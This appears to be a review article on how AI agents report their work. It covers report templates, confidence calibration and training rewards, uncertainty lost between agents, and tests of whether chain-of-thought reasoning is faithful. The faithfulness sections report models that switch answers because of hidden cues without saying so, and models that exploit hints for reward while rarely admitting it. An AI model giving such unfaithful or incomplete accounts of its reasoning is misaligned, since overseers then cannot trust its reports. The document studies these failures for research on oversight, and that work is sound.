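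The residents found invented content, meaning statements without support in the source, in only 11 of the 920 reports. Omissions were more common. Among the 100 reports that differed most from their corrected versions, the main error was incomplete copying in 63 and invention in four. Puttkammer and colleagues also cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions affected 3.45% of sentences and invented content 1.47%. They add that published rates of invention in medical summaries range from 1.5% to 62%, depending on the task and the definition.

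They consider omissions easier to manage than invented statements, because readers can see an empty field but can't see that a statement was invented. This is only partly right, because the field will say "not mentioned" both when the model overlooks a sentence about the left kidney and when the radiologist never described the kidney. A reader would have to open the original report to find out which happened.

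Choosing the template was harder for the model than filling it in. It picked the best template for 83.0% of reports covering one body region but only 29.7% of those covering several. The residents corrected only reports whose template they thought suitable, so the figures on content do not include the effects of a badly chosen template.

*Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (Hartsock, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious system, which moves each original sentence under a standard heading without rewriting it. Two radiologists independently reviewed 45 of its reports and agreed that it had omitted nothing important and invented nothing.

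They were less impressed by the benefit. Both rated the new version better than the original in one case, worse in three and about the same in 23, and they disagreed on the other 18. The one report whose new version both preferred was the only one not originally organised by organ. A template may add little where authors already write in good order. It could do more for agents' reports, where the order and headings vary between jobs, but these two studies began with findings that a radiologist had already made, whereas an agent reporting its own work has to supply the content as well as arrange it.

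### Fifty-three bug reports with a template and a check

Liu and colleagues tested their own advice by submitting 53 reports to maintainers. The reports described faults that AI had found through fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail. Each report gave the version tested, the affected component, the smallest input that caused the failure, the commands to build and run the program, and the error trace.

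The submitters reran every reproducer on the latest version, and colleagues checked whether the test was misusing the program. Each report disclosed the use of AI, and its submitter stayed responsible for answering questions. Maintainers confirmed 69.81% of these reports, compared with 25.51% of the AI-discovered reports in the researchers' wider collection.

Both percentages count reports without a clear verdict as unconfirmed, and separating these out changes the picture:

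| | 53-report trial | AI-discovered reports in the wider data |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 53 | 396 |
| Received a clear verdict | 74% | 38% |
| Confirmed, among those with a verdict | 95% | 68% |
| Confirmed, among all reports | 70% | 26% |

Maintainers were about twice as likely to reach a verdict on a report from the trial, and 1.4 times as likely to confirm it when they did. So most of the gap in confirmed reports comes from maintainers reaching a verdict at all. This could be due to both the template and a named person who replies, since maintainers often leave AI-discovered reports unanswered.

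The trial's 95% confirmation rate could also come from the kind of fault reported. Fuzzing produces a failure that anyone can trigger, while a fault found by reading source code may be theoretical, with nobody having seen it happen. In the wider data, only about 4% of the AI-discovered reports came from fuzzing, and more than half came from reading source code. Across all reporters, maintainers confirmed 72.65% of the fuzzing reports on which they reached a verdict. That is lower than the trial's rate, so the choice of fuzzing may not explain the whole difference.

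The researchers' skill is another likely cause of the success rate. Three of them have published fuzzing tools, and they knew which mistakes such tests tend to produce. They also reviewed the findings before submission, which could have raised the success rate by holding back weak findings as well as by improving the reports on good ones. Liu and colleagues do not say how many findings they held back. As with I-PASS, the template was introduced along with checking and personal responsibility, and there was no control group. To test the template alone, researchers could send half of a set of findings with the template and half as the agent first wrote them, then have the same people answer questions about both.

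### Correcting one report and improving the next

A comment on a report may correct an error in that report or improve the sender's later reports. This distinction matters more for an AI agent than for a resident, because a correction carries over to a model's later sessions only if someone stores it where the model will read it.

For single reports, there is evidence about the quality of comments but little about their effects. The system by Hartsock and colleagues also looks for contradictions, such as a finding on the left in one section and on the right in another. It flagged 90 of 638 reports. Radiologists reviewed 45 reports, most of them flagged, and agreed that the system had correctly found a mismatch in 27 and raised a false alarm in five. In one further case, it reported a conflict over the patient's sex because it had mistaken a research coordinator's name for the patient's. But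 the reports were one to three years old, and nobody sent the comments to the radiologists who wrote the reports. The study therefore cannot show whether those radiologists would have fixed the errors, or changed something correct because of a false alarm.

I-PASS remains the best evidence that feedback improves later reports. Senior doctors watched residents hand over patients and told them what to change, and in the orthopaedic programme the improvement lasted 18 months. But the feedback came with training and a template, and a resident who has learned to give a contingency plan will remember to do so the next week.

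Few studies have directly tested whether feedback improves AI reports. Outcomes could in principle serve as feedback, but Liu and colleagues found that maintainers replied to fewer than one in five reports of AI-discovered bugs within 30 days.

Reports that involve AI have nonetheless improved. Within projects, the share of highly complete reports rose by 5.41 percentage points per quarter from 2024 to September 2026, and among reports with a verdict, the share confirmed rose by 4.89 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to stronger models and to tools that automatically capture details of the user's system. Comments on earlier reports may also have contributed, but these trends do not isolate their effect. The share of reports without a verdict grew from 43% to 52% over the same period, so the confirmation figures cover a shrinking share of all reports.

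The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* would preserve the material that such learning needs. When a person edits an agent's draft, the protocol stores the exact change with a reason and searchable tags. Storing edits does not by itself improve reports, but a company could collect all the edits marked "overstated test coverage" and use them to revise the agent's instructions.

Puttkammer's residents corrected 2,791 fields, and the researchers used these corrections to score the system. A good further experiment would have been to rewrite the instructions using half of the corrections, then test whether the model made fewer errors on new reports. For an agent that reports its own work, the new tasks would have to differ from the corrected ones, or the agent might only learn to avoid the particular mistakes already pointed out. Rewarding a model for honest reports during training can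 also change its later reports, but it alters the model itself.

### A template for one finding

The payroll message from the first section shows how a form might apply these results. Suppose the Sunday rate is £24 an hour, the Monday rate is £16, and timesheet 17 records a shift from 20:00 on Sunday to 02:00 on Monday. No study has tested this exact template, so the last column gives the reason for each field, not proof that it works.

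| Field | Entry | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The overtime routine pays the hours after midnight on a Sunday shift at Monday's rate. | Maintainers want a brief explanation first. |
| Observed | Timesheet 17: the program paid £128. Output saved as run 3. | It separates what happened from what the agent inferred, and gives the manager a record to open. |
| How to reproduce | Load timesheet 17 in version 4.2 and run the overtime routine. | The 53 reports by Liu and colleagues all included a reproducer that a person had rerun. |
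| Expected, and why | £144, if the Sunday rate covers the whole shift. This is an assumption. I have not read the staff contract. | The finding is false if the assumption is wrong. |
| Sources in conflict | The staff handbook gives one rate for a Sunday shift. The program's settings end the Sunday rate at midnight. Unresolved. | Bishop and colleagues keep both versions when two accounts disagree. |
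| Checked | 40 stored timesheets that included night shifts. Three came out below the Sunday rate. Output saved as run 3. | The manager can count the low results herself. |
| Not checked | Holiday pay. The number of staff affected. | A blank could mean that the agent looked and found nothing. |
| Decision and contingency | Read the contract before approving the attached fix. If the Sunday rate ends at midnight, reject the finding. | I-PASS includes plans for what might go wrong. |
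| Recipient's summary | The manager writes one line on what she is approving. | I-PASS has the receiver sum up the message. |

The form omits the 90% from the original message, because it now names the contract as the main remaining doubt.

A form like this can also do harm. Suppose it requires an entry under "number of staff affected". If three of the 40 timesheets the agent checked were low, it can apply that proportion to the company's 1,600 employees and enter 120. But the agent had picked timesheets with night shifts, which may not represent the whole staff. The manager now has a precise but unsupported figure, and she may well repeat it to the finance director.

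Bug reports show signs of this problem. Reports involving AI were 8.93 percentage points more likely to state the expected behaviour than other reports from the same project and quarter. Liu and colleagues suggest that a language model can infer this behaviour from an error message. But the project decides what its program should do, so the model's inference may be wrong. Among the reports that maintainers rejected, incorrect technical claims were 14.44 percentage points more common in the AI-discovered ones. Neither figure proves that required fields cause agents to invent content. Showing that would require comparing the same agent with and without those fields.

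A sensible precaution is to let the agent fill in any field with "not checked", "checked and found nothing" or "does not apply", and to require a link to a saved record for anything else. The radiology system could similarly answer "not mentioned", which may be one reason it invented so little, although it also had a finished text to copy from. For the payroll finding, the accurate entry would be "Staff affected: not checked. This needs every Sunday night timesheet for the year." The manager can then decide whether the number is worth another run before Friday.

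## Can a system say how sure it is? Tests of stated confidence

When the payroll agent can name its main doubt, a figure such as 90% adds little. Figures are more useful to someone with a hundred findings and time to check half of them, because they can show which to check first. That works only if the findings an agent marks as doubtful are wrong more often than the others.

### Calibration in numbers

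Suppose an agent sends a security team 100 findings, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and reviewers confirm 70 of them. The calibration gap is the stated confidence minus the share confirmed, or 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, so the agent is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The Brier score is the average, over all findings, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if confirmed, 0 if not). Each of the 70 confirmed findings contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the other 30 contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.7 + 24.3 = 25, so the average over the 100 findings is 0.25. Lower scores are better, and an agent that wrote "50%" on every finding would also score 0.25.

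If the agent had written 70% on everything, the gap would be zero and the Brier score 0.21, but the team would not know which findings to check first. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that any constant figure equal to the overall accuracy has this defect. If the agent instead marked 50 findings 90%, of which 45 were real, and the other 50 findings 50%, of which 25 were real, it would still be perfectly calibrated, and the team could see which findings were more likely to be real.

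| | 90% on all | 70% on all | 90% on half, 50% on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, out of 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Calibration gap | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| False findings caught by checking the least certain 50 | About 15 of 30 | About 15 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

AUROC measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true finding has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Adding 20 points to every stated confidence would ruin good calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

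Real agents state many different levels of confidence, so researchers usually sort the answers into ten bands by stated confidence. They measure the size of the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, then average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. This average is called the expected calibration error, and it depends partly on how many bands the researcher chooses. Measuring it also requires a fair number of past findings. An agent that is right 90% of the time will still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time, so a bad result on ten findings is weak evidence of poor calibration.

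### Ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it as a number or a phrase. Researchers can also read the probabilities the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes the answer. They can run the same task several times and see how often the answers agree, or train a separate program, called an estimator, to predict from past cases whether an answer is right.

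| Method | What it requires | Can the overseer of a closed model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | A line in the prompt | Yes |
| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind each word | Only if the provider releases them, which many do not |
| Repeated runs | Several finished answers to the same task | Yes, at several times the cost |
| Estimator that reads the text | Past answers with known outcomes | Yes, if someone has recorded the outcomes |
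| Estimator that reads internal activity | The model's internal values | No |

Asking an agent how sure it is works surprisingly well once it has finished a research task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five open models on three sets of hard questions, two of which require long web searches. The confidence the agents stated at the end had a mean AUROC of 0.85 and beat every token-probability measure for every model on every set.

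They also compared stated confidence with repeated runs for two of the models, using eight runs per task. One common measure groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If all eight answers agree, the entropy is zero. Stated confidence did better on both sets of web-search questions, while entropy did better on the third set, which consisted of expert-level exam questions. A model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain by this measure, and an agent that changes files may not be able to repeat the task.

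Token probabilities have a different weakness, overconfidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) averaged the probabilities of the tokens in each final answer. The averages distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.72) but were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.36. The model had usually settled on an answer in its chain of thought, so it gave that answer's tokens probabilities near 1 whether the answer was right or wrong.

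Small models may be worse at stating how sure they are than at revealing doubt in other ways. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested an untrained model with 7 billion parameters in three environments. The model's stated confidence hardly predicted its success, and its token probabilities were a better predictor in all three.

How well a separate estimator performs depends on the cases it has learned from. Damani and colleagues trained one on a model's answers to questions about short passages. Its calibration error was 0.07 on similar questions and 0.24 on six other collections of questions.

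### Why a reward for correct answers teaches no doubt

Companies train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model tries many answers, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the model has a 10% chance of guessing right, a guess earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the score. OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that training and tests reward confident guessing in this way, according to Longterm Wiki's *Why language models hallucinate*.

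Rewarding a model only for correct answers can still change its confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training raised the average confidence of one 8-billion-parameter model from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model became more accurate but also more overconfident.

Damani and colleagues add a Brier penalty to the reward. Let *a* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *q* be the confidence the model states. The reward is then

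*a* − (*q* − *a*)².

Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being correct. With probability *p* the model earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and with probability 1 − *p* it earns −*q*². The average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is a square, so it can only reduce the reward, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. Reporting the true probability is therefore the best strategy. If the answer is right 70% of the time, reporting 70% earns 0.49 on average, while reporting 50% or 90% earns 0.45.

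If the model reports its confidence accurately, its expected score is *p*², which rises with *p*, so it also has an incentive to give the answer most likely to be correct. The Brier penalty alone would not ensure this, because a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

Other penalties that look reasonable fail one of these tests. If the penalty is the plain distance between *q* and the outcome, then at *p* = 0.7 the average penalty is 0.42 for writing 70% and 0.30 for writing 100%, so the model does better by claiming certainty. A logarithmic penalty makes the true probability the best report for any given answer, but it can be so large that a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than an honest attempt. An attempt with a 50% chance of being right, reported as 50%, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer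 reported as 0% scores zero.

### What such training achieves

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 20,000 questions that require combining facts from more than one paragraph. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs so that uncertainty would often be justified.

| | Reward for correctness only | With the Brier penalty |
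|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, questions like those in training | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other collections | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other collections | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The training nearly eliminated the error on familiar questions and roughly halved it on unfamiliar ones, to an average of 21 points. That is still a large error, and overseers will often ask unfamiliar questions. The trained model could also assign high confidence to two contradictory answers.

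The researchers separately tested whether part of the gain came from the instruction to reason about uncertainty before giving a figure. Giving the same instruction to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without that reasoning. An overseer who adds "think carefully about how sure you are" to a prompt should therefore expect little improvement in calibration.

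Wang and colleagues found that the reward is limited partly because models rarely state low confidence before this training. Three open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning scores only the confidence values a model produces, and it adjusts each value in proportion to how often the model produces it. A model that hardly ever writes "20%" therefore gets little chance to learn when 20% would be right. In one of their tests, the accuracy of a model trained with the Brier reward fell by 39.1% when it moved from an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

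Their remedy is to teach the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each question 50 times, and they set a target for each answer halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is (0.6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.8 for a right answer and (0.6 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.3 for a wrong one. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples at each target. With Damani's reward, this reduced the calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions, and improved the ranking on both.

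Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, argue that the problem is the written number itself. A model chooses the number at random from several candidates, as it does every other word, and in practice it uses the same few values whether its answer is right or wrong. The paper's method instead reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculates confidence as the high token's share of their combined probability. If the model gives the high token a probability of 6% and the low token 2%, the confidence is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. This value can vary smoothly, and training can correct it directly. Only a provider could add the method to a closed model, because it requires both training and access to token probabilities.

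All of these experiments used small open models. The derivation applies to a model of any size, but the gains may not.

### Short questions and long tasks

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Some questions were unanswerable by design, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guesses among four options and always writes 25% will have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that.

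Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, and Gemini gave the most (82.7%), so Claude's equal score suggests that its confidence was more informative. Claude tended to be underconfident in all four question categories. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.367, so an overseer can't assume that a good result for one model extends to a cheaper version. The test predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

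Agents do much worse at predicting whether a software task succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models each attempt 100 repairs to real programs. A second copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, then estimated the chance of success.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
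| Repairs that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after reading the repair | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before any work began | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the repair | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a prompt to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished repair did not help the models tell good repairs from bad ones, and may have made them worse at it, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code makes the models more confident. In one case, a model estimated before work began that a change to a web browser had a 45% chance of succeeding, and wrote that the biggest risk was not knowing the exact name of a setting. After reading a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed. A reviewer could have learned what to look up from the sentence about the setting, but not from either percentage.

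Asking the model to find bugs instead of judging correctness improved calibration. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but only because the model lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad repairs. The other two models lowered their estimates more on failed repairs, which may mean that they found some of the faults. A simple formula that maps stated figures onto observed success rates brought GPT-5.2-Codex's error down to 0.01. An overseer who records outcomes can fit such a formula for any closed model, though one fitted to 100 tasks may do less well on new ones. The formula doesn't change the order of the findings, so it can't help anyone decide what to check first.

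These results look far worse than the AUROC of 0.85 for research agents. One likely reason is that the research agents could check their answers against details in the questions. For example, one question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador, so an agent could check a candidate against each clue. A coding agent that cannot run the tests has no comparable way to check its work. The studies also used different models, and the research agents judged their own work.

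Even for the research agents, no measure predicted failure well halfway through a task; none had a mean AUROC above 0.60. In the headmaster search, the agent's stated confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four steps, then rose to 85% when it tried a new combination of clues and found the right man. On one set of questions, agents changed direction like this an average of 8.5 times per task, so an early confidence figure often referred to a line of search the agent later dropped. Li and colleagues had more success restarting tasks that ended with low confidence than intervening midway.

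Hathidara tried to train earlier warnings. At every step, the agent states the chance that the whole attempt will succeed, and training applies a Brier penalty based on the gap between that figure and the eventual outcome. In a text game about household tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could identify from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained much harder. An overseer could therefore use the figure to decide which jobs to delegate, but should be slower to stop a job because the figure has dropped.

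### What a single percentage leaves out

Suppose the payroll agent is 95% sure that it read the right files, 95% sure that it used this year's pay table and 80% sure that the contract sets the Sunday rate for the whole shift. If these three judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 72%. Another agent might reach 72% because it was sure of the contract but had doubts about the pay table. An overseer would need to check the contract in the first case and the pay table in the second, but can't tell which from the 72% alone.

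The problem grows with the length of the job. If each of ten independent steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. That overall figure does not show whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in one step. Asking for a figure at every step would produce more numbers than most people would read, so it would be more practical to have the agent name the one or two steps it is least sure of.

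### How doubt disappears between agents

Many jobs now pass through several agents before a person sees the result. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how information about an agent's uncertainty can be lost between steps. Suppose an agent has to choose one of three search queries. It might give them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, or of 36%, 34% and 30%. In both cases it sends the first query, and the search tool receives the same text. In the second case, the next agent gets search results with no sign that the first agent rated the three queries almost equally.

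When an agent turns an uncertain choice into a clean query, a completed form or a fluent answer, whoever receives it treats the choice as settled. This has been called confidence laundering. The next agent can still judge the answer on its merits, but it can't tell which alternatives the first agent nearly chose.

In a small experiment, Shi and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer each question 20 times with web search, and used the spread of its answers to measure its uncertainty. They then tested how well a second program could detect that uncertainty. The program did best when it received the answer along with the first model's internal values, and worse when it received the answer alone, with a score, or with a written description of the doubt. Sharing internal values may help when one company controls both systems, but people cannot read those values, and Shi and colleagues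 recommend adding a readable summary when people need to inspect the result.

*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether passing on a single trained confidence figure is enough to help. They used the two-token method to give each agent a calibrated confidence. In the sequential handoff, the first agent researches part of a question and sends its answer, evidence and confidence to a second agent, which completes the work. The second agent learns during training to use the confidence figure.

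| Arrangement | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| One trained agent working alone | 50.47% |
| Two trained agents, no confidence passed | 47.49% |
| Two trained agents, calibrated confidence passed | 59.00% |
| The same pair with the confidence hidden | 50.00% |
| The same pair with the confidence replaced by random values | 49.32% |

Without a confidence figure, two agents sharing the work did worse than one agent alone. When the figure was provided, the second agent searched more if the first was unsure. The test with hidden figures may exaggerate their value somewhat, because the second agent had learned to expect them, but the pair trained without any confidence figures did no better.

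A wrong confidence figure can do more harm than a missing one. When the second agent reviewed solutions to mathematics problems, hiding the confidence figures reduced accuracy only from 78.69% to 77.42%, since the agent could still judge the solutions itself. Random figures reduced accuracy to 73.07%. In another system, where two agents reported to a third, removing the main calibration step from the third agent's training made the system less accurate than one that passed no confidence figures.

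The final confidence figure also helped direct further work. Sending the least confident 20% of answers back for another search raised accuracy in the sequential handoff by 0.74 percentage points, while rechecking a random 20% lowered it by 0.17. The gain is small, but it took no more work than the random recheck. These agents learned what their partner's figures meant from thousands of training examples, and few human recipients will ever have that many.

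### Numbers, verbal scales and statements of what was not checked

People who write for decision-makers often prefer words to percentages. The US intelligence community's directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, fixes what those words mean:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
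| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The ranges make it possible to check whether an agent uses the terms correctly. If it calls 100 findings "very likely" and reviewers confirm 70, it used the wrong term. Without the table, nobody could show that, and readers may attach quite different ranges to the same word. However, the terms are less precise than percentages. "Very likely" covers both 82% and 94%, which would mean 18 and 6 false findings out of 100, respectively.

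ICD 203 also separates how likely something is from how confident an analyst is in the basis for that judgement, and tells analysts not to put both in the same sentence. An agent that says it is "90% confident" blurs the two. We have excellent grounds for giving a coin toss a 50% chance of heads. The payroll agent might also put the chance of a fault at 50%, but only because it has not read the contract, and ten minutes of reading could move that figure close to 0% or 100%.

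Wang and colleagues compared scales directly, though not with the ICD 203 terms. They trained the same model to express confidence as low, medium or high, as a digit from 0 to 9, or as a probability to two decimal places. With their full method, the finest scale ranked answers best. On mathematics it was also the best calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.86 (0.80 for the three words) and a calibration error of 0.086 (0.159 for the three words). On general questions, the digits had a slightly lower calibration error than the finest scale (0.167 compared with 0.182). When the researchers used the Brier reward without first teaching the model the whole scale, the three words had the lowest calibration error on general questions (0.241, compared with 0.328 for the finest scale). A finer scale helps only if the model can use it, so two decimal places from an untested model are false precision.

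"I have not read the staff contract" contains no probability, but the manager can see from it what to do next. A reader can also check it in a single report by looking for the contract file in the trajectory, whereas checking a percentage requires a tally of outcomes. However, such statements don't rank findings, so a security team with 100 findings, each followed by a list of things the agent did not check, would still need a way to choose where to start. They also cover only the gaps the agent noticed.

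So the choice depends on how many similar findings a recipient gets and whether anyone records how they turn out. The security team has reason to ask for percentages, track how often the findings prove right, and adjust the percentages to match. The manager has one finding and a Friday deadline, so two sentences would be more useful: "It is likely (55–80%) that the program underpays these shifts. I have not read the staff contract, which would settle the question."

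## Does the stated reasoning match the reasoning used? Experiments on models

In one version of the payroll case, a former employee's comment in the code, "midnight shifts wrong??", led the agent to the overtime routine, but the agent gave another reason in its report. Researchers test models for omissions like this using thousands of questions at a time. They mostly study the chain of thought, because it is usually the fullest account a model gives of how it reached an answer.

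### Hints, edits and measurements inside the network

In a hint test, the experimenter adds a cue to a question, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and checks whether the model switches its answer to the option the cue favours. If it does, but its reasoning does not mention the cue, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the design to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that such cues swayed models on a range of reasoning tasks without appearing in the models' explanations.

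In an intervention test, the experimenter keeps the question the same and changes the model's written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after half of the text is removed, the model probably did not need that half. If a paraphrase changes the answer, the answer may have depended on something other than the meaning of the words. The results varied greatly between tasks. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, adds that larger and more capable models seemed less faithful, and suggests that a strong model can often solve a problem internally and write a plausible explanation afterwards.

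Researchers can also compare an explanation with the activations, the numbers the network computes for each token. They can read these numbers, or overwrite some of them and see what changes.

| Design | What the experimenter does | Sign of an unfaithful account | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Adds a cue to the question | The cue changes the answer, and the reasoning omits it | Whether a mention describes how the cue worked |
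| Intervention test | Cuts, alters or paraphrases the reasoning | The answer stays the same whatever the text | Whether the text omits other factors |
| Internal-state test | Reads or alters activations | The explanation conflicts with the measured computation | Whether the method found the relevant part of the network |

The best-known hint test is Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not indicate a full account. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

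### A hint test in numbers

Young extended this work to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a cue and then again with each cue. Five of the cues added text:

- a Stanford professor believes the answer is a certain option;
- the model itself chose that option in an earlier conversation;
- data tags attached to the question give that option as the answer;
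- the automatic grader expects that option;
- someone obtained that answer through unauthorised access to the answer key.

For each question, all the cues pointed to the same wrong option. A sixth cue moved that option to the top of the list, but Young left this cue out of the main count because it added no text and changed few answers.

| | Count |
|---|---|
| Answers given with a written cue (498 questions × 12 models × 5 cues) | 29,880 |
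| Answers that switched to the option in the cue | 10,276 |
| Of these, the reasoning acknowledged relying on the cue | 7,161 |
| Of these, it did not | 3,115 |

The faithfulness rate is 69.7% (7,161 of 10,276 switched answers). Dividing by all 29,880 answers would give a misleadingly low 24%, because most of those answers had not switched and so had no influence to acknowledge. The 3,115 unacknowledged switches make up 10.4% of all answers given with a cue. This figure is useful for estimating how often an overseer would meet a hidden influence if every task contained such a cue.

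The count of switches only approximates how often the cue changed the answer. Almost any change to a prompt can alter an answer, so a model that switched for another reason would be counted as unfaithful for not mentioning a cue it had not used. The test also misses cases where the cue strengthened a choice the model was already going to make.

The share of texts counted as acknowledging a cue depends heavily on how they are judged. The 69.7% comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. Young's other method accepted any recognisable mention, sent only the remaining texts to three language models for judgement, and gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 97.3% with the other method. So nearly all the texts mentioned the professor, but only about half presented the opinion as a reason for the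 answer. Someone reading the others would know that the cue was there but could still underestimate its effect.

The choice of method also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the looser method and seventh under the stricter one. Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

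Under the stricter method, the models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Size explained little of this. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The kind of cue mattered more:

| Cue | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| The professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| Answer in the data tags | 69.9% |
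| What the grader expects | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models were more open about cues that looked like cheating than about social pressure. So an agent might well tell the manager that it used a leaked answer, but not that it followed her guess that the fault was in the overtime routine.

All of these cues were wrong, whereas the comment in the payroll code was right. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of task. If agents behave the same way, the manager would rarely hear about a tip that helped and would overestimate how well the agent finds faults on its own.

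An overseer would also have to read the reasoning, because the final answers left out most acknowledgements of the cue. Young searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with the cue, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a model asked to select one option may just write very little in its answer.

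### When the written steps matter

Written reasoning may mention every cue and still play no part in producing the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) combined edits to the reasoning with measurements inside a small model, Qwen 3-4B. The model had to judge whether requests to a music assistant were safe, and the researchers inserted a flawed step halfway through its reasoning. They called a case hard if such errors made the model's performance significantly worse, and easy if the model could ignore them.

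To see what happened inside the model, the researchers averaged its activations for unsafe requests and subtracted the average for safe ones. This gave a direction that separates the two groups. They then measured how closely the model's activations lined up with that direction at each step of the reasoning. The flawed step shifted the activations for several steps afterwards in hard cases, but its effect was small and soon faded in easy ones. This suggests that in easy cases the model was writing reasoning it did not use.

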